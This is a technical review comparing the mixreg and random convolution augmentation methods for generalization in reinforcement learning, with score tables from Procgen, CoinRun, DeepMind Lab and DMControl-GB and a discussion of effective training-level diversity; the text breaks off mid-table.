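The reviewer who criticized the ablation in the paper by Wang and colleagues also offered two other reasons why mixreg might work, one of which concerns Procgen. By the reviewer's count, eight of the 16 games have a fixed camera, and seven of those have a static background picture. Averaging two frames with the same background keeps the background sharp but makes everything that moves faint or blurred. Mixreg might therefore help the network learn which parts of the image to ignore, an advantage that would disappear with a moving camera.

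They agreed that averaging exposes static parts of the image, but replied that mixreg did better in games with changing backgrounds. The way mixreg picks pairs is another reason to doubt the explanation, because the effect needs two frames with the same background, and with 500 training levels few pairs come from the same level. Different levels can share a background, but if a game had 34 backgrounds, as CoinRun does, only about 3% of pairs would match by chance. The explanation could still hold for things that look the same in every level, such as a fixed border, but it is unlikely to account for most of the benefit.

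The reviewer's other explanation was that mixreg may simply make reinforcement learning work better, with higher test scores as a by-product. This is harder to dismiss, because mixreg agents also learned faster on the training levels, where a method that only prevented overfitting would normally slow learning down. The reply to the review did not address this point.

Mixreg may help by making the network more resistant to noise. When Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the final test error was 16.6% with ordinary training and 6.4% with mixup. The advantage of a jump is also a noisy label, since it depends on what followed in one attempt, and a network that fits such noise less closely could learn faster. However, the CIFAR-10 test used $\alpha=8$, which makes most blends nearly even, so the result may not carry over to mixreg's much weaker blending.

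The fine-tuning results are inconclusive, because an agent that has learned more from its training levels would probably have better features too. Training on unlimited levels would be a cleaner test, because the agent would have no fixed set of levels to overfit. Any remaining advantage for mixreg would then have to come from better optimization.

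## What do the two methods gain on unseen Procgen levels?

On unseen Procgen levels, mixreg usually beats plain PPO, while random convolution more often does worse. Three groups published such tests in 2020, but they used different difficulty settings, numbers of training levels and lengths of training, so comparing scores only within one paper is safest.

### Mixreg on 500 hard levels

Wang and colleagues used Procgen's hard mode, with 500 training levels, 200 million time steps and three runs of each method. To save computation, they ran most of their tests on six games. They first excluded Bossfight, Chaser and Leaper, where PPO showed no large generalization gap, and Maze and Heist, where PPO did about as well as random play. They then drew Caveflyer, Climber, Dodgeball, Fruitbot, Jumper and Starpilot at random from the other eleven games.

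Mixreg beat PPO by a large margin and improved on it more consistently than batch normalization or a penalty on large weights. Random convolution, random cropping and coloured cutout all did worse than mixreg, and in some games worse than PPO. Wang and colleagues published these results as graphs without a table of scores, so the exact margin is hard to determine.

The choice of games probably favors mixreg, because a method that narrows the generalization gap can help most where the gap is large. Wang and colleagues also ran mixreg on all 16 games, again reporting the results as graphs, but they compared it only with PPO. Those results therefore don't show whether mixreg does better than random convolution.

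Mixreg kept its advantage with two or four times as many channels in the network, and when Rainbow replaced PPO. On Fruitbot the final test score barely improved, but the agent reached it in fewer steps. Another experiment combined mixreg with a weight penalty, random cropping and coloured cutout on Starpilot, a shooting game where such methods already beat PPO. Adding mixreg raised the test score further and narrowed the gap between training and test scores. That experiment didn't pair mixreg with random convolution.

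Wang and colleagues also included network randomization, but left out the step that averages over several random filters at test time. Averaging had raised success on CoinRun, so the comparison probably understates how well network randomization works, by an unknown amount. The omission can't explain the poor results of plain random convolution, because that version comes from RAD, whose agents act on clean images and have no filters to average.

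### Random convolution in RAD

Laskin and colleagues trained agents in easy mode for 20 million time steps, three times per method, on 100 or 200 levels of three games. They tried eight alterations. These are the average scores on unseen levels:

| Game | Training levels | PPO | Random convolution | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 100 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 (crop) |
| Bigfish | 200 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 6.7 (crop) |
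| Starpilot | 100 | 18.0 | 7.4 | 22.4 (coloured cutout) |
| Starpilot | 200 | 20.3 | 11.0 | 24.5 (either cutout) |
| Jumper | 100 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 (colour jitter) |
| Jumper | 200 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.9 (colour jitter) |

Random convolution scored below PPO in five of the six rows, and in those five it was the worst of the eight alterations or tied for worst. In the remaining row it scored 0.3 higher than PPO, which is less than the spread between PPO's three runs.

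The Bigfish scores are very low. Keshari (2026) found in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that an agent pressing buttons at random on unseen easy levels scores 0.84 on Bigfish and 1.67 on Starpilot. Random convolution's 1.2 on Bigfish is therefore little better than no training. The agent that scored 11.0 on Starpilot had clearly learned something, but much less than PPO.

RAD's mismatched probability ratio may cause some of the damage, since random convolution did no harm on Starpilot when Raileanu and colleagues used it in DrAC.

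### All 16 games

The widest comparison comes from Raileanu and colleagues. They trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million time steps, ten times per method, and averaged the final scores over 100 episodes. They then divided each game's score by PPO's score on the same game. With $R_g$ for a method's score on game $g$, its mean is

$$\frac{100}{16}\sum_{g=1}^{16}\frac{R_g}{R_g^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

| Method | Training levels, mean | Unseen levels, mean | Unseen levels, median |
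|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Network randomization | 87.6 | 78.0 | 91.6 |
| Mixreg | 104.2 | 114.6 | 105.9 |
| RAD, best alteration for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 | 114.2 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 | 118.5 |
| DrAC, cropping in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 | 114.0 |
| UCB-DrAC, alteration chosen during training | 118.9 | 139.7 | 118.5 |

The means give heavy weight to games where PPO scores low. On Dodgeball, DrAC raised the score from 1.7 to 4.3, which alone adds nearly ten points to its mean. A rise from 26.7 to 28.2 on Fruitbot adds 0.4 points. The median better reflects a typical game, and by that measure mixreg gains about 6% and network randomization loses about 8%. Mixreg's median on the training levels was 95.8, so it did slightly worse than PPO on familiar levels.

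With ten runs per method, mixreg's mean is about five standard errors above PPO's, and network randomization's is below PPO's by a margin at least as clear. DrAC's mean is only about 1.5 standard errors above RAD's. DrAC's mean fell to 126.6 without its value-function penalty and to 115.4 without its policy penalty.

The scores for RAD and DrAC provide little evidence about random convolution, because Raileanu and colleagues picked the best of eight alterations for each game. Cropping was best on nine games (eight according to their text), colour jitter on three, and flipping and rotation on one each. Random convolution was best on CoinRun and Jumper. Its gains on those two games contribute about one point to DrAC's mean of 138.1.

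The best alteration was picked by its score on unseen levels, which could inflate the result. UCB-DrAC avoids this by choosing alterations during training. It favours those that recently led to high returns on the training levels, but still tries the others occasionally. It did just as well as the best single alteration, so the inflation is probably small.

Another variant, Meta-DrAC, learns the weights of the convolution instead of drawing them at random. Its layer has the same shape as the one in network randomization. Meta-DrAC's mean score was 101.2 and its median was 101.7, so learning the filter gave almost no benefit over PPO.

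### Where network randomization helped and where it failed

The average of 78.0 combines very different results from game to game. The table below gives the scores on unseen levels, sorted by how well network randomization did relative to PPO. The last column shows the random-play scores that Keshari measured separately for eight of the games.

| Game | PPO | Network randomization | RAD | DrAC | Alteration used by RAD and DrAC | Random play |
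|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 4.0 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 8.7 | Crop | 0.84 |
| Bossfight | 7.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 7.5 | Flip | 0.09 |
| Chaser | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 5.7 | Crop | – |
| Dodgeball | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | Crop | 0.47 |
| Starpilot | 24.7 | 8.8 | 33.4 | 29.5 | Crop | 1.67 |
| Plunder | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 | Crop | – |
| Miner | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 9.8 | Colour jitter | 1.17 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 | Random convolution | – |
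| Fruitbot | 26.7 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 28.2 | Crop | −2.66 |
| Climber | 5.7 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 | Colour jitter | – |
| Heist | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | Crop | 3.15 |
| Ninja | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 | Colour jitter | – |
| Caveflyer | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 6.3 | Rotation | – |
| CoinRun | 8.5 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | Random convolution | 3.28 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 5.3 | Crop | – |
| Maze | 5.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 6.6 | Crop | – |

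(For PPO on Dodgeball, Raileanu and colleagues print 11.7. This must be a misprint for 1.7, because PPO scored only 4.2 on its training levels and only 1.7 roughly reproduces the reported averages.)

Six games account for nearly all of network randomization's loss to PPO. It scored between 15% and 60% of PPO's result on Bigfish, Bossfight, Chaser, Dodgeball, Starpilot and Plunder, and averaged 105% on the other ten games. It was clearly ahead on CoinRun, Leaper and Maze, but its small leads on Ninja and Caveflyer are within the noise.

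Small objects may be part of the problem in Bossfight, Dodgeball, Starpilot and Plunder, which all involve projectiles that a random filter can blur or give nearly the same colour as the background. But this should also hurt the agent in training, so it probably doesn't fully explain the drop on new levels. On Starpilot, network randomization scored 26.3 on its training levels, not far below PPO's 29.8, but only 8.8 on new ones. On Dodgeball, it fell from 4.3 to 0.5.

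Some of these test scores look wrong. On Leaper, network randomization scored 3.2 in training and 6.2 on unseen levels, although unseen levels should be no easier. IBAC-SNI, a method that adds noise inside the network, has even stranger scores on Heist, with 4.8 in training and 9.8 on unseen levels. Heist gives a reward of 10 for a solved level and 0 otherwise, so IBAC-SNI solved 48% of its training levels and 98% of the unseen ones, if the scores are right. Raileanu and colleagues ran both methods from other groups' code, so a plausible cause is that training and test scores were measured differently. That could have distorted the results in either direction.

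The broad pattern still seems real, because Laskin and colleagues got similar results with different code, but the exact figure of 78.0 is less certain. With 200 training levels, their random convolution scored 1.2 on Bigfish, 11.0 on Starpilot and 5.2 on Jumper, close to network randomization's 0.6, 8.8 and 5.3.

Comparing scores with random play also changes how some of the gains look. On Heist, DrAC's 4.0 is 67% higher than PPO's 2.4, but random play earns 3.15. PPO had learned nothing that carried over to new Heist levels, and DrAC very little. Keshari evaluated agents on a different sample of levels, so small differences from the random-play scores are not meaningful.

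How an agent turns its probabilities into actions can matter more than the perturbation. In Keshari's tests on Miner, briefly trained PPO agents earned 5.93 when they sampled actions from their probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, compared with 1.17 for random play. The released code for mixreg, RAD and UCB-DrAC samples actions from the agent's probabilities, so this should not bias the comparisons, but the rankings might not hold for agents that always take the most probable action. The mixreg and RAD code reports a running average from the last part of training instead of testing the finished policy.

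### Why did random convolution win on CoinRun and lose here?

Lee and colleagues tested their CoinRun agents on scenes with artwork the agents had not seen before. Procgen uses one generator for both training and test levels, so a new level has a new layout but mostly familiar artwork. Suppose a game picks each level's background at random from 34 pictures, the number CoinRun has. In 200 training levels, each picture appears about six times on average, and the chance that a particular one never appears is about 0.3%.

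Colour is a useful cue when new levels reuse familiar artwork. If an enemy is red in both the training levels and the new ones, a policy can safely react to red. Random convolution trains the policy not to rely on this cue, which makes the task harder to learn in exchange for protection against a change that rarely happens in the test.

Mixreg alters the images much less, because most of its blends stay close to one of the two original images. Wang and colleagues similarly explain the poor results of random convolution, cropping and cutout by saying that these methods add little variety and create a new difference between training and test images.

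The best evidence comes from Laskin and colleagues, who tested RAD under both conditions. On Lee and colleagues' CoinRun test, with half of the artwork held out, random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutout all improved generalization more than cropping did. On Bigfish and Starpilot, with ordinary Procgen test levels, cropping beat random convolution by a wide margin. The reversal can't be due to a difference between research groups, but it could be partly due to the different games.

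Procgen's own version of CoinRun provides a partial check. A coin is worth 10, so network randomization's score of 9.3 means it solved 93% of new levels, against 85% for PPO. The method still helps when the artwork is familiar, but the gain is eight percentage points, compared with more than 40 with new backgrounds on a single level. CoinRun may suit the method. For all 16 games, Raileanu and colleagues also used the settings that had worked best on CoinRun, which probably put network randomization at a disadvantage on the other 15.

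An agent can score well on Procgen without ignoring the background. UCB-DrAC raised the average score on unseen levels by 40%, but it still represented most scenes differently when the background changed. Raileanu and colleagues tested this by replacing the background of each observation with one from another Procgen game and applying the cycle-consistency test, which checks whether a network represents matching moments of play alike. Only 27.7% of frames passed the two-way test with UCB-DrAC, compared with 20.5% with PPO.

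The success of cropping fits this explanation too. A random crop shifts the whole scene by a few pixels, so the agent practises with objects in slightly different positions. This is closer to what changes in a Procgen test than a new colour scheme is, although it doesn't create new layouts. To settle the question, someone would have to train each method with the same code, both on all of the artwork in every Procgen game and on only half of it.

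### Against later methods

Other approaches soon overtook both methods. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, list the same means and standard deviations for network randomization (mean 78.0) and mixreg (mean 114.6) as the 2020 comparison, so they probably reused the earlier results rather than replicating them independently. On the same scale, prioritized level replay, which chooses training levels by how much the agent can still learn from them, scored 128.3, and phasic policy gradient, which trains the policy and value function in separate phases, scored 152.2. Raileanu and Fergus's own method, IDAAC, scored 163.7, a gain over PPO more than four times mixreg's.

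IDAAC changes how the agent learns its value function and leaves the images unaltered. In an example from the game Ninja, two levels start with the same arrangement of objects, and the best first move in both is to go right. PPO finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.999 per step, the first image has a value of 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one. To predict both values, the network has to distinguish the levels, and the easiest way is by background color, which is black in one and blue in the other. If the policy shares the network, it also uses these features, which are useless on new levels.

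A random convolution would not reliably hide this clue. The layer only multiplies pixel values by its weights and adds the results, so a pure black region, where every value is zero, stays black under every filter.

Raileanu and Fergus instead use one network for the policy and another for the value function. The policy network also learns to predict advantages, which depend less on how long a level is. This version, called DAAC, scored 162.3. IDAAC adds a penalty that stops the policy's features from revealing which of two frames came first in an episode. It scored 1.4 points higher, which is well within the noise, so the separate networks and advantage predictions account for almost all of the improvement.

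Recent Procgen papers often use PPO or these later methods as baselines. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares against PPO and DAAC on eight games, with 500 hard levels and 50 million time steps. *Representation Convergence* (2025), which trains agents to imitate one another, starts from PPO and cites mixreg as earlier work.

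*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) comes closer to mixreg's aim of a smoother policy. It penalizes complexity in PPO's policy network, without altering images or blending targets, and trains on 500 hard levels of four of the six games that Wang and colleagues used. The penalty improved final performance on Dodgeball, Fruitbot and Starpilot, and sped up learning on Jumper.

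## How many extra training levels is a perturbation worth?

A perturbation that raises the score on unseen levels partly substitutes for additional training levels. Its effective diversity is the number of real training levels that an unperturbed agent would need to reach the same test score. If an agent trained with mixreg on 500 levels scores as well on unseen levels as a plain PPO agent trained on 1,000, the effective diversity is 1,000, and mixreg is worth 500 extra levels.

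### Reading the number off a curve

Let $F(n)$ be the test score of a plain agent trained on $n$ levels and $G(n)$ the score of a perturbed one. Then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = F^{-1}\big(G(n)\big), \qquad \text{extra levels} = n_{\text{eff}} - n.$$

On a graph, a horizontal line at the perturbed agent's score meets the plain agent's curve at the number of levels the plain agent needs to reach that score. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) use the same method for image classifiers in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* They fit each curve with a power law, $ax^{-c}+b$, so they can invert it between the measured points.

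In the 2018 CoinRun results, the deeper network solved 80.3% of new levels after training on 500 levels and 95.9% after training on 4,000. Suppose an agent trained on 500 levels with a perturbation solved 88%, which is 49% of the way between those two scores. If the score rises by the same amount each time the number of levels doubles, the effective diversity is $500 \times 8^{0.49}$, or about 1,400 levels.

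On this part of the curve, an error of one percentage point in the score changes the estimate by about 14%. Between 4,000 and 16,000 levels, the score rises by 1.9 points, so the same error changes the estimate by a factor of two. If the perturbed agent scores higher than a plain agent can with any number of levels, the perturbation has no equivalent in training levels.

The last case occurs with photographs. Geiping and colleagues found that with 50,000 training images, TrivialAug, a varied mixture of strong alterations, was worth about 100,000 more. Its value fell quickly as the training set grew, because the altered images do not quite match real ones. Mirroring was worth less on smaller training sets but still helped at up to 350,000 images. That figure must be an extrapolation, since their dataset has only about 200,000. When they tested on artificially corrupted photographs, the stronger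 alterations were worth more than any number of extra clean images.

Random convolution probably behaves the same way when the test uses new artwork. More CoinRun levels drawn from the same half of the artwork would give PPO new layouts but no new backgrounds, so its curve would probably flatten well below a perfect score. On ordinary Procgen levels, where the artwork is familiar, random convolution can have a negative value. Effective diversity therefore depends on the perturbation, the test and the training-set size. The photograph results also don't cover mixup, because Geiping and colleagues left out methods that change the labels.

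### Curves for Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues measured the plain curve for all 16 Procgen games by training PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and found that closing the generalization gap can take as many as 10,000 levels. They made 500 levels the standard training set because generalization begins to take effect near that number. Effective diversity is also convenient to measure there, provided the curve is rising.

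Real levels prevent memorization, and in many games adding more of them beyond a certain number also raised the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which what the agent learns on some levels helps it with others. A perturbation has to match both benefits to replace real levels.

An agent can also use fewer levels than are available. In another experiment, the agent played a fixed sequence of levels and had to finish each one to see the next. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level. When the order became random at test time, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

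Wang and colleagues plotted test scores against the number of training levels for PPO and mixreg. Mixreg scored higher across different numbers of levels and needed fewer levels to match PPO, which is direct evidence that it provides more effective diversity than the training levels alone. They published the curves only as graphs and did not calculate the equivalent number of extra levels, so it is hard to say whether mixreg is worth 20% more levels or three times as many.

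The curves also cannot show that variety causes the improvement. One reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues suspected that mixreg simply makes PPO learn better. If so, PPO with mixreg would score higher after the same training time, and the formula would count that improvement as extra levels.

### Does augmentation replace twice as many levels?

Laskin and colleagues say that RAD with 100 training levels outperforms PPO with 200 on Bigfish and Starpilot. Their scores allow a rough estimate for each alteration. The table gives the number of levels PPO would need to match an agent trained on 100 altered levels, again assuming that the score rises evenly with each doubling:

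| Alteration | Bigfish | Starpilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | over 200 | 200 | under 100 |
| Coloured cutout | 100 | over 200 | 170 |
| Black cutout | 130 | under 100 | 140 |
| Colour jitter | under 100 | under 100 | over 200 |
| Random convolution | under 100 | under 100 | 130 |

The claim holds for one alteration in each game, but not the same one in every game. Picking the best of eight alterations, with three runs of each, makes it look somewhat better than it is. On Bigfish, cropping beat PPO with 200 levels by 5.4 to 4.3, a lead of 2.7 standard errors. On Starpilot, coloured cutout beat it by 22.4 to 20.3, a lead of only 1.6 standard errors. The Jumper column is mostly noise, because PPO's scores with 100 and 200 levels (5.2 and 6.0) are barely distinguishable.

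The cropping result is puzzling because Wang and colleagues report that the released RAD code cut a 64 by 64 pixel window out of a 64 by 64 pixel observation, which would leave the image unchanged. The published runs may have used different code. Raileanu and colleagues also found a large gain from cropping on Bigfish, so the effect is probably real.

Random convolution did much worse. With 200 training levels, it scored no higher than PPO with 100 on any of the three games, so by this measure, using it was equivalent to losing at least half of the training levels.

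### One recoloured scene against many simulated ones

When only appearance changes, the exchange rate looks very different. Lee and colleagues compared random convolution and feature matching in a single scene with domain randomization, which trained plain PPO on many scenes from the simulator. These are the scores in unseen scenes, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Task | PPO, one scene | PPO, many scenes | Random convolution, one scene |
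|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab maze | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 218.3 ± 99.2 (16 scenes) | 358.2 ± 81.5 |
| Block lifting | 59.2 ± 31.9 | 168.8 ± 155.8 (25 scenes) | 356.8 ± 15.4 |

At face value, one randomly filtered scene is worth more than 16 simulated scenes in the maze and more than 25 in block lifting. But results vary so widely between runs that random convolution leads domain randomization by only about two standard errors in both tasks. With three runs of each method, chance could produce such a gap more than one time in ten. Its lead over PPO trained on one scene is much less likely to be due to chance.

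The training scenes were also less varied than you would expect from their number. The 16 maze scenes combined four floor styles with four wall styles, so PPO trained on only eight different surfaces. The test used six other floors and six other walls. For block lifting, the 25 scenes combined five table colours with five block colours, and in the test scenes the floor changed too. If the floor stayed the same throughout training, PPO was not trained to ignore it.

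In the maze, going from one scene to 16 added 163 points, or about 41 per doubling. If each further doubling added as much, PPO would need about 170 scenes to reach 358. That number means little here, because the experiment's ten floor styles and ten wall styles allow only 100 combinations.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their method works better than adding a finite number of scenes. The results fit that conclusion but do not show that random convolution beats domain randomization in general. A simulator could also give every surface a new random colour in each episode, which would be a fairer comparison for a filter that changes thousands of times during training.

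### Counting what each method adds

A random convolution is linear in its weights, so every filtered version of a frame $s$ is a weighted sum of 81 fixed images:

$$f(s;\phi)=\sum_{k=1}^{81}\phi_k\,B_k(s)$$

Each $B_k(s)$ is a copy of one colour channel of the frame, shifted by at most one pixel and placed in one output channel. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels can be treated as a point in a space of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 dimensions. All the filtered versions of one frame span at most 81 of these dimensions, or 0.7%. In block lifting, where the frames are 84 by 84 pixels, they span at most 81 of 21,168, or 0.4%.

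In practice the variety is even narrower, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and the nine shifted copies of a channel are therefore nearly identical. In flat regions the layer reduces to a 3×3 colour matrix with only nine numbers. It also gives flat regions of the same colour the same new colour, whereas a simulator can recolour each object separately.

Mixreg adds the line segments between pairs of recorded frames. A batch of 65,536 frames has about 2.1 billion pairs. Each segment is one-dimensional, but the segments from one frame to all the others point in many directions and could in principle span all 12,288 dimensions. However, they only cover directions in which the recorded frames already differ.

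Dimension alone is a poor measure of an alteration's usefulness, which depends on whether the added images differ from the originals in the way that test levels do. Adding independent noise to every pixel would reach all 12,288 dimensions, but the agent would still see the same pits in the same places against the same sky. Cropping, as Wang and colleagues implemented it, enlarges the frame to 75 by 75 pixels and cuts out a 64 by 64 window. The window has 12 × 12 = 144 possible positions, so each frame has 144 versions rather than a continuous range. Yet cropping was the best alteration on nine of the 16 games in the comparison by Raileanu and colleagues.

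### A recoloured level can be played, but a blend cannot

A random layer with fixed weights turns a level into another level with the same rules. If the layer makes the sky purple, the sky stays purple from frame to frame, and jumping still puts the character in the air. Combining 500 CoinRun levels with the roughly 12,200 filters in a training run gives about six million possible levels, all built on the same 500 layouts. An agent visits only some of these levels.

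A frame that blends 70% of a pit with 30% of a corridor belongs to no level, so the game has no rule for which frame comes next when the agent presses "jump". PPO can still train on the blended frame because mixreg computes the advantages and value targets from real play before blending them.

Mixreg blends stored frames that it pairs at random. The agent may have jumped in one and walked in the other, so the two recorded outcomes need not follow from a single button press. Blends would have successors in a game that ran two levels at once, with their pictures superimposed and each button press controlling both characters. 500 levels would give 124,750 such pairs, but mixreg doesn't collect experience from this double game.

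This makes it hard to answer another reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues, who asked for a more rigorous account of the added diversity, perhaps in terms of the number of new decision problems that mixing creates. Random convolution produces levels that can be counted, but the count is not useful, because six million recoloured levels did not help on most Procgen games. Mixreg creates no new decision problems to count. Effective diversity can be measured for either method because it needs only test scores, but for the same reason it does not explain where a gain comes from.

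### Are other perturbations only "local"?

Wang and colleagues argue that cutout, cropping and random convolution perturb frames only locally, which adds little diversity, while mixreg interpolates between frames from different levels. But random convolution's perturbations are not local if "local" means a short distance in pixels.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the weights have variance 1/27. The filtered image then has the same average squared size as the original, apart from small losses at the borders. Since the weights average zero, the cross term vanishes:

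$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(s;\phi)-s\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(s;\phi)\rVert^2+\lVert s\rVert^2\approx 2\lVert s\rVert^2$$

Two real frames of equal size $\lVert s\rVert$ are at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert s\rVert$ apart, because their squared distance is $2\lVert s\rVert^2-2\,s_i\cdot s_j$ and no pixel is negative. A random filter typically moves a frame at least this far, so it changes the frame at least as much as replacing it with one from another level would. With its usual setting, mixreg moves a frame on average only about a tenth of the way towards the frame it is mixed with.

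However, the paper uses the term "state feature space", so "local" may refer to the situation in the game. The claim is reasonable in that sense, because a recoloured pit is still the same pit. But Wang and colleagues do not measure distances in that space, and a blend that is 95% pit is also still mostly the same pit. Recolouring is also not a small change for an ordinary network, since a new background alone cut PPO's success on a single CoinRun level from 100% to 34.6%.

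Their evidence that these alterations add little diversity is that the alterations did poorly on Procgen. This is circular if low diversity is also supposed to explain the scores. Their other explanation, a new difference between training and test images, fits random convolution better.

### What theory can prove

Recent proofs about zero-shot generalization do not establish how many extra training levels either method is worth. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that two algorithms can find a near-optimal policy for new environments using only a fixed set of experience recorded in several training environments. Both algorithms use pessimistic estimates of a policy's value.

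A result closer to the question comes from Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They study distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the actions of a trained agent. The new levels differ from the training levels by symmetries, which are changes that leave the best action the same. Let $G$ be the full group of symmetries, $B$ the part of it that the training levels cover, and $\psi(g)$ the matrix that applies symmetry $g$ to an observation. For the average of $N$ distilled networks, they prove that with high probability

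$$J^*-J\;\le\;K\Big(\kappa\,C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt N}\Big),\qquad \kappa=\max_{g\in G}\,\min_{b\in B}\lVert\psi(g)-\psi(b)\rVert.$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible return on the test levels, $J$ is the return of the averaged policy, and $K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $N$. The number $\kappa$ is the distance from the worst-covered test variation to the nearest training variation. It measures how well the training levels cover the test variations, which the number of levels alone does not measure.

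Their example is a robot arm that reaches for a goal. In training, its shoulder sits at a few evenly spaced angles around the goal, and in the test it can sit at any angle. For rotations in a plane, $\kappa$ is $2\sin(90°/m)$ with $m$ training angles:

| Training angles | $\kappa$ | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

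With four angles, averaging 100 networks instead of using one raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.98, but doubling the number of angles raised it more.

The theorem does not apply to random convolution or mixreg. It requires symmetries that preserve the norm of every observation and that another symmetry in the group can undo. A random filter changes an image's norm and can permanently erase fine stripes, and mixreg changes the target as well as the image. The proof also assumes infinitely wide networks and a game in which $\gamma L_T(1+L)<1$, where $L_T$ and $L$ limit how sharply the game and the policy respond to small changes. With Procgen's discount of 0.999, this would require differences between similar situations to shrink or stay about the same at every step. A platform game can violate this condition, because one pixel can decide whether the character lands or falls.

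Their experiments suggest that exact symmetry matters less than variety. In a harder version of the arm task, a network distilled from the agent's ordinary attempts scored 0.39 on new levels. Adding attempts from starting poses that completed the symmetry raised the score to 0.48, and adding attempts from random poses raised it to 0.49. All the extra data came from the original training levels, so an agent can get more varied data without new levels or altered images.

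*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) calls a state reachable if some policy could encounter it during training. In its example, four training levels each have their own background colour and starting position, so colour predicts position until the agent has trained on every reachable state. Wider exploration can break that link with real frames. But a frame with a purple sky that no training level contains, or one that blends two levels, is unreachable, so only a perturbation can add it.

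## Do they protect an agent against moving backgrounds?

Random convolution protects an agent well against new colours, but much less well against video backgrounds. Random overlay, which blends each observation with an unrelated photograph, works better against video. None of the main comparisons includes mixreg, which probably offers little protection to an agent that trains in a single scene.

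### A plain scene in training, colours or video in the test

*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) compared random convolution with random overlay on five tasks from DMControl-GB. The agent has to make a two-legged robot walk, keep it standing, swing up a pole on a cart, catch a ball in a cup, or keep an object spinning with a finger. These are continuous control tasks, in which the agent chooses how hard to push each joint instead of picking a move from a list. It sees three consecutive frames at once, so it can judge speed.

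All training takes place in one scene with fixed colours and a plain background. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the best possible score is 1,000. The tests change only the images:

- Hard colour: the robot, the floor and the background all get random new colours.
- Easy video: a natural video plays in the background, but the floor stays.
- Hard video: the video replaces the floor as well, so only the robot still looks familiar.

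### Blending in a photograph

With $o$ for the observation and $p$ for a photograph, random overlay gives the network

$$\tilde{o} = (1-\delta)\,o + \delta\,p,\qquad \delta = 0.5.$$

Overlay blends an observation with a photograph, usually from Places, a collection of ten million pictures of scenes. The photograph always gets half the weight, which makes overlay much stronger than a typical mixreg blend of two observations. Overlay leaves the training target unchanged, whereas mixreg blends the two observations' targets too.

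The source of the second image determines which backgrounds the agent sees in training. If every observation comes from one scene, any two of them have the same background colour $b$, and mixreg produces $\lambda b + (1-\lambda)b = b$. The robot's limbs blur together, but the background doesn't change, so mixing them doesn't train the agent to ignore it. Mixreg might do better if the training scenes had several backgrounds.

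Random convolution recolours a uniform background but keeps it uniform. Overlay can add edges to it. If the background has a brightness of 0.3 everywhere, averaging it with a photograph that has a dark pixel (0.1) next to a bright one (0.9) gives 0.2 and 0.6, which creates an edge. A video is full of such edges, and some of them may look like a limb. An agent that trains with overlay constantly has to pick out the robot from a cluttered scene, which random convolution never requires.

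Overlay only roughly imitates a video background. It also covers the robot, halving the robot's contrast with the background, while a video leaves the robot untouched. If all three frames of an observation get the same photograph, the added background doesn't move, so the network doesn't learn to separate the robot's motion from motion behind it. The floor also remains faintly visible under every photograph, while the hard video test removes it completely.

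### Convolution and overlay in SVEA

Strong perturbations can destabilize value learning, because the network computes its targets from its own estimates, which vary widely when the images do. Hansen and colleagues designed their method, SVEA, to avoid this. It computes the target $q$ from an unaltered next observation, then trains the value network to predict it from both the clean observation $s$ and an altered copy $\tilde{s}$:

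$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a)-q\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(\tilde{s},a)-q\big)^2$$

The policy trains only on clean observations, but it can still learn to handle altered ones because it shares its image-processing layers with the value network.

Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA with six perturbations: random convolution, overlay, cutout, blur, rotation and affine jitter (random geometric distortions). Training was about equally stable with all of them. They also added the same perturbations to DrQ, a baseline that uses small random shifts of the image, and SVEA learned faster in 27 of 30 combinations of task and perturbation. Scores on the hard colour test, however, depended strongly on the perturbation, with convolution, overlay and affine jitter doing best, so stable training with a perturbation did not guarantee good generalization.

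That six-way comparison covers only colours. For video, Hansen and colleagues compared convolution and overlay, with five runs of each. DrQ uses only the random shifts here:

| Task | DrQ, colour | Convolution, colour | Overlay, colour | DrQ, easy video | Convolution, easy video | Overlay, easy video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 520 | 760 | 749 | 682 | 612 | 819 |
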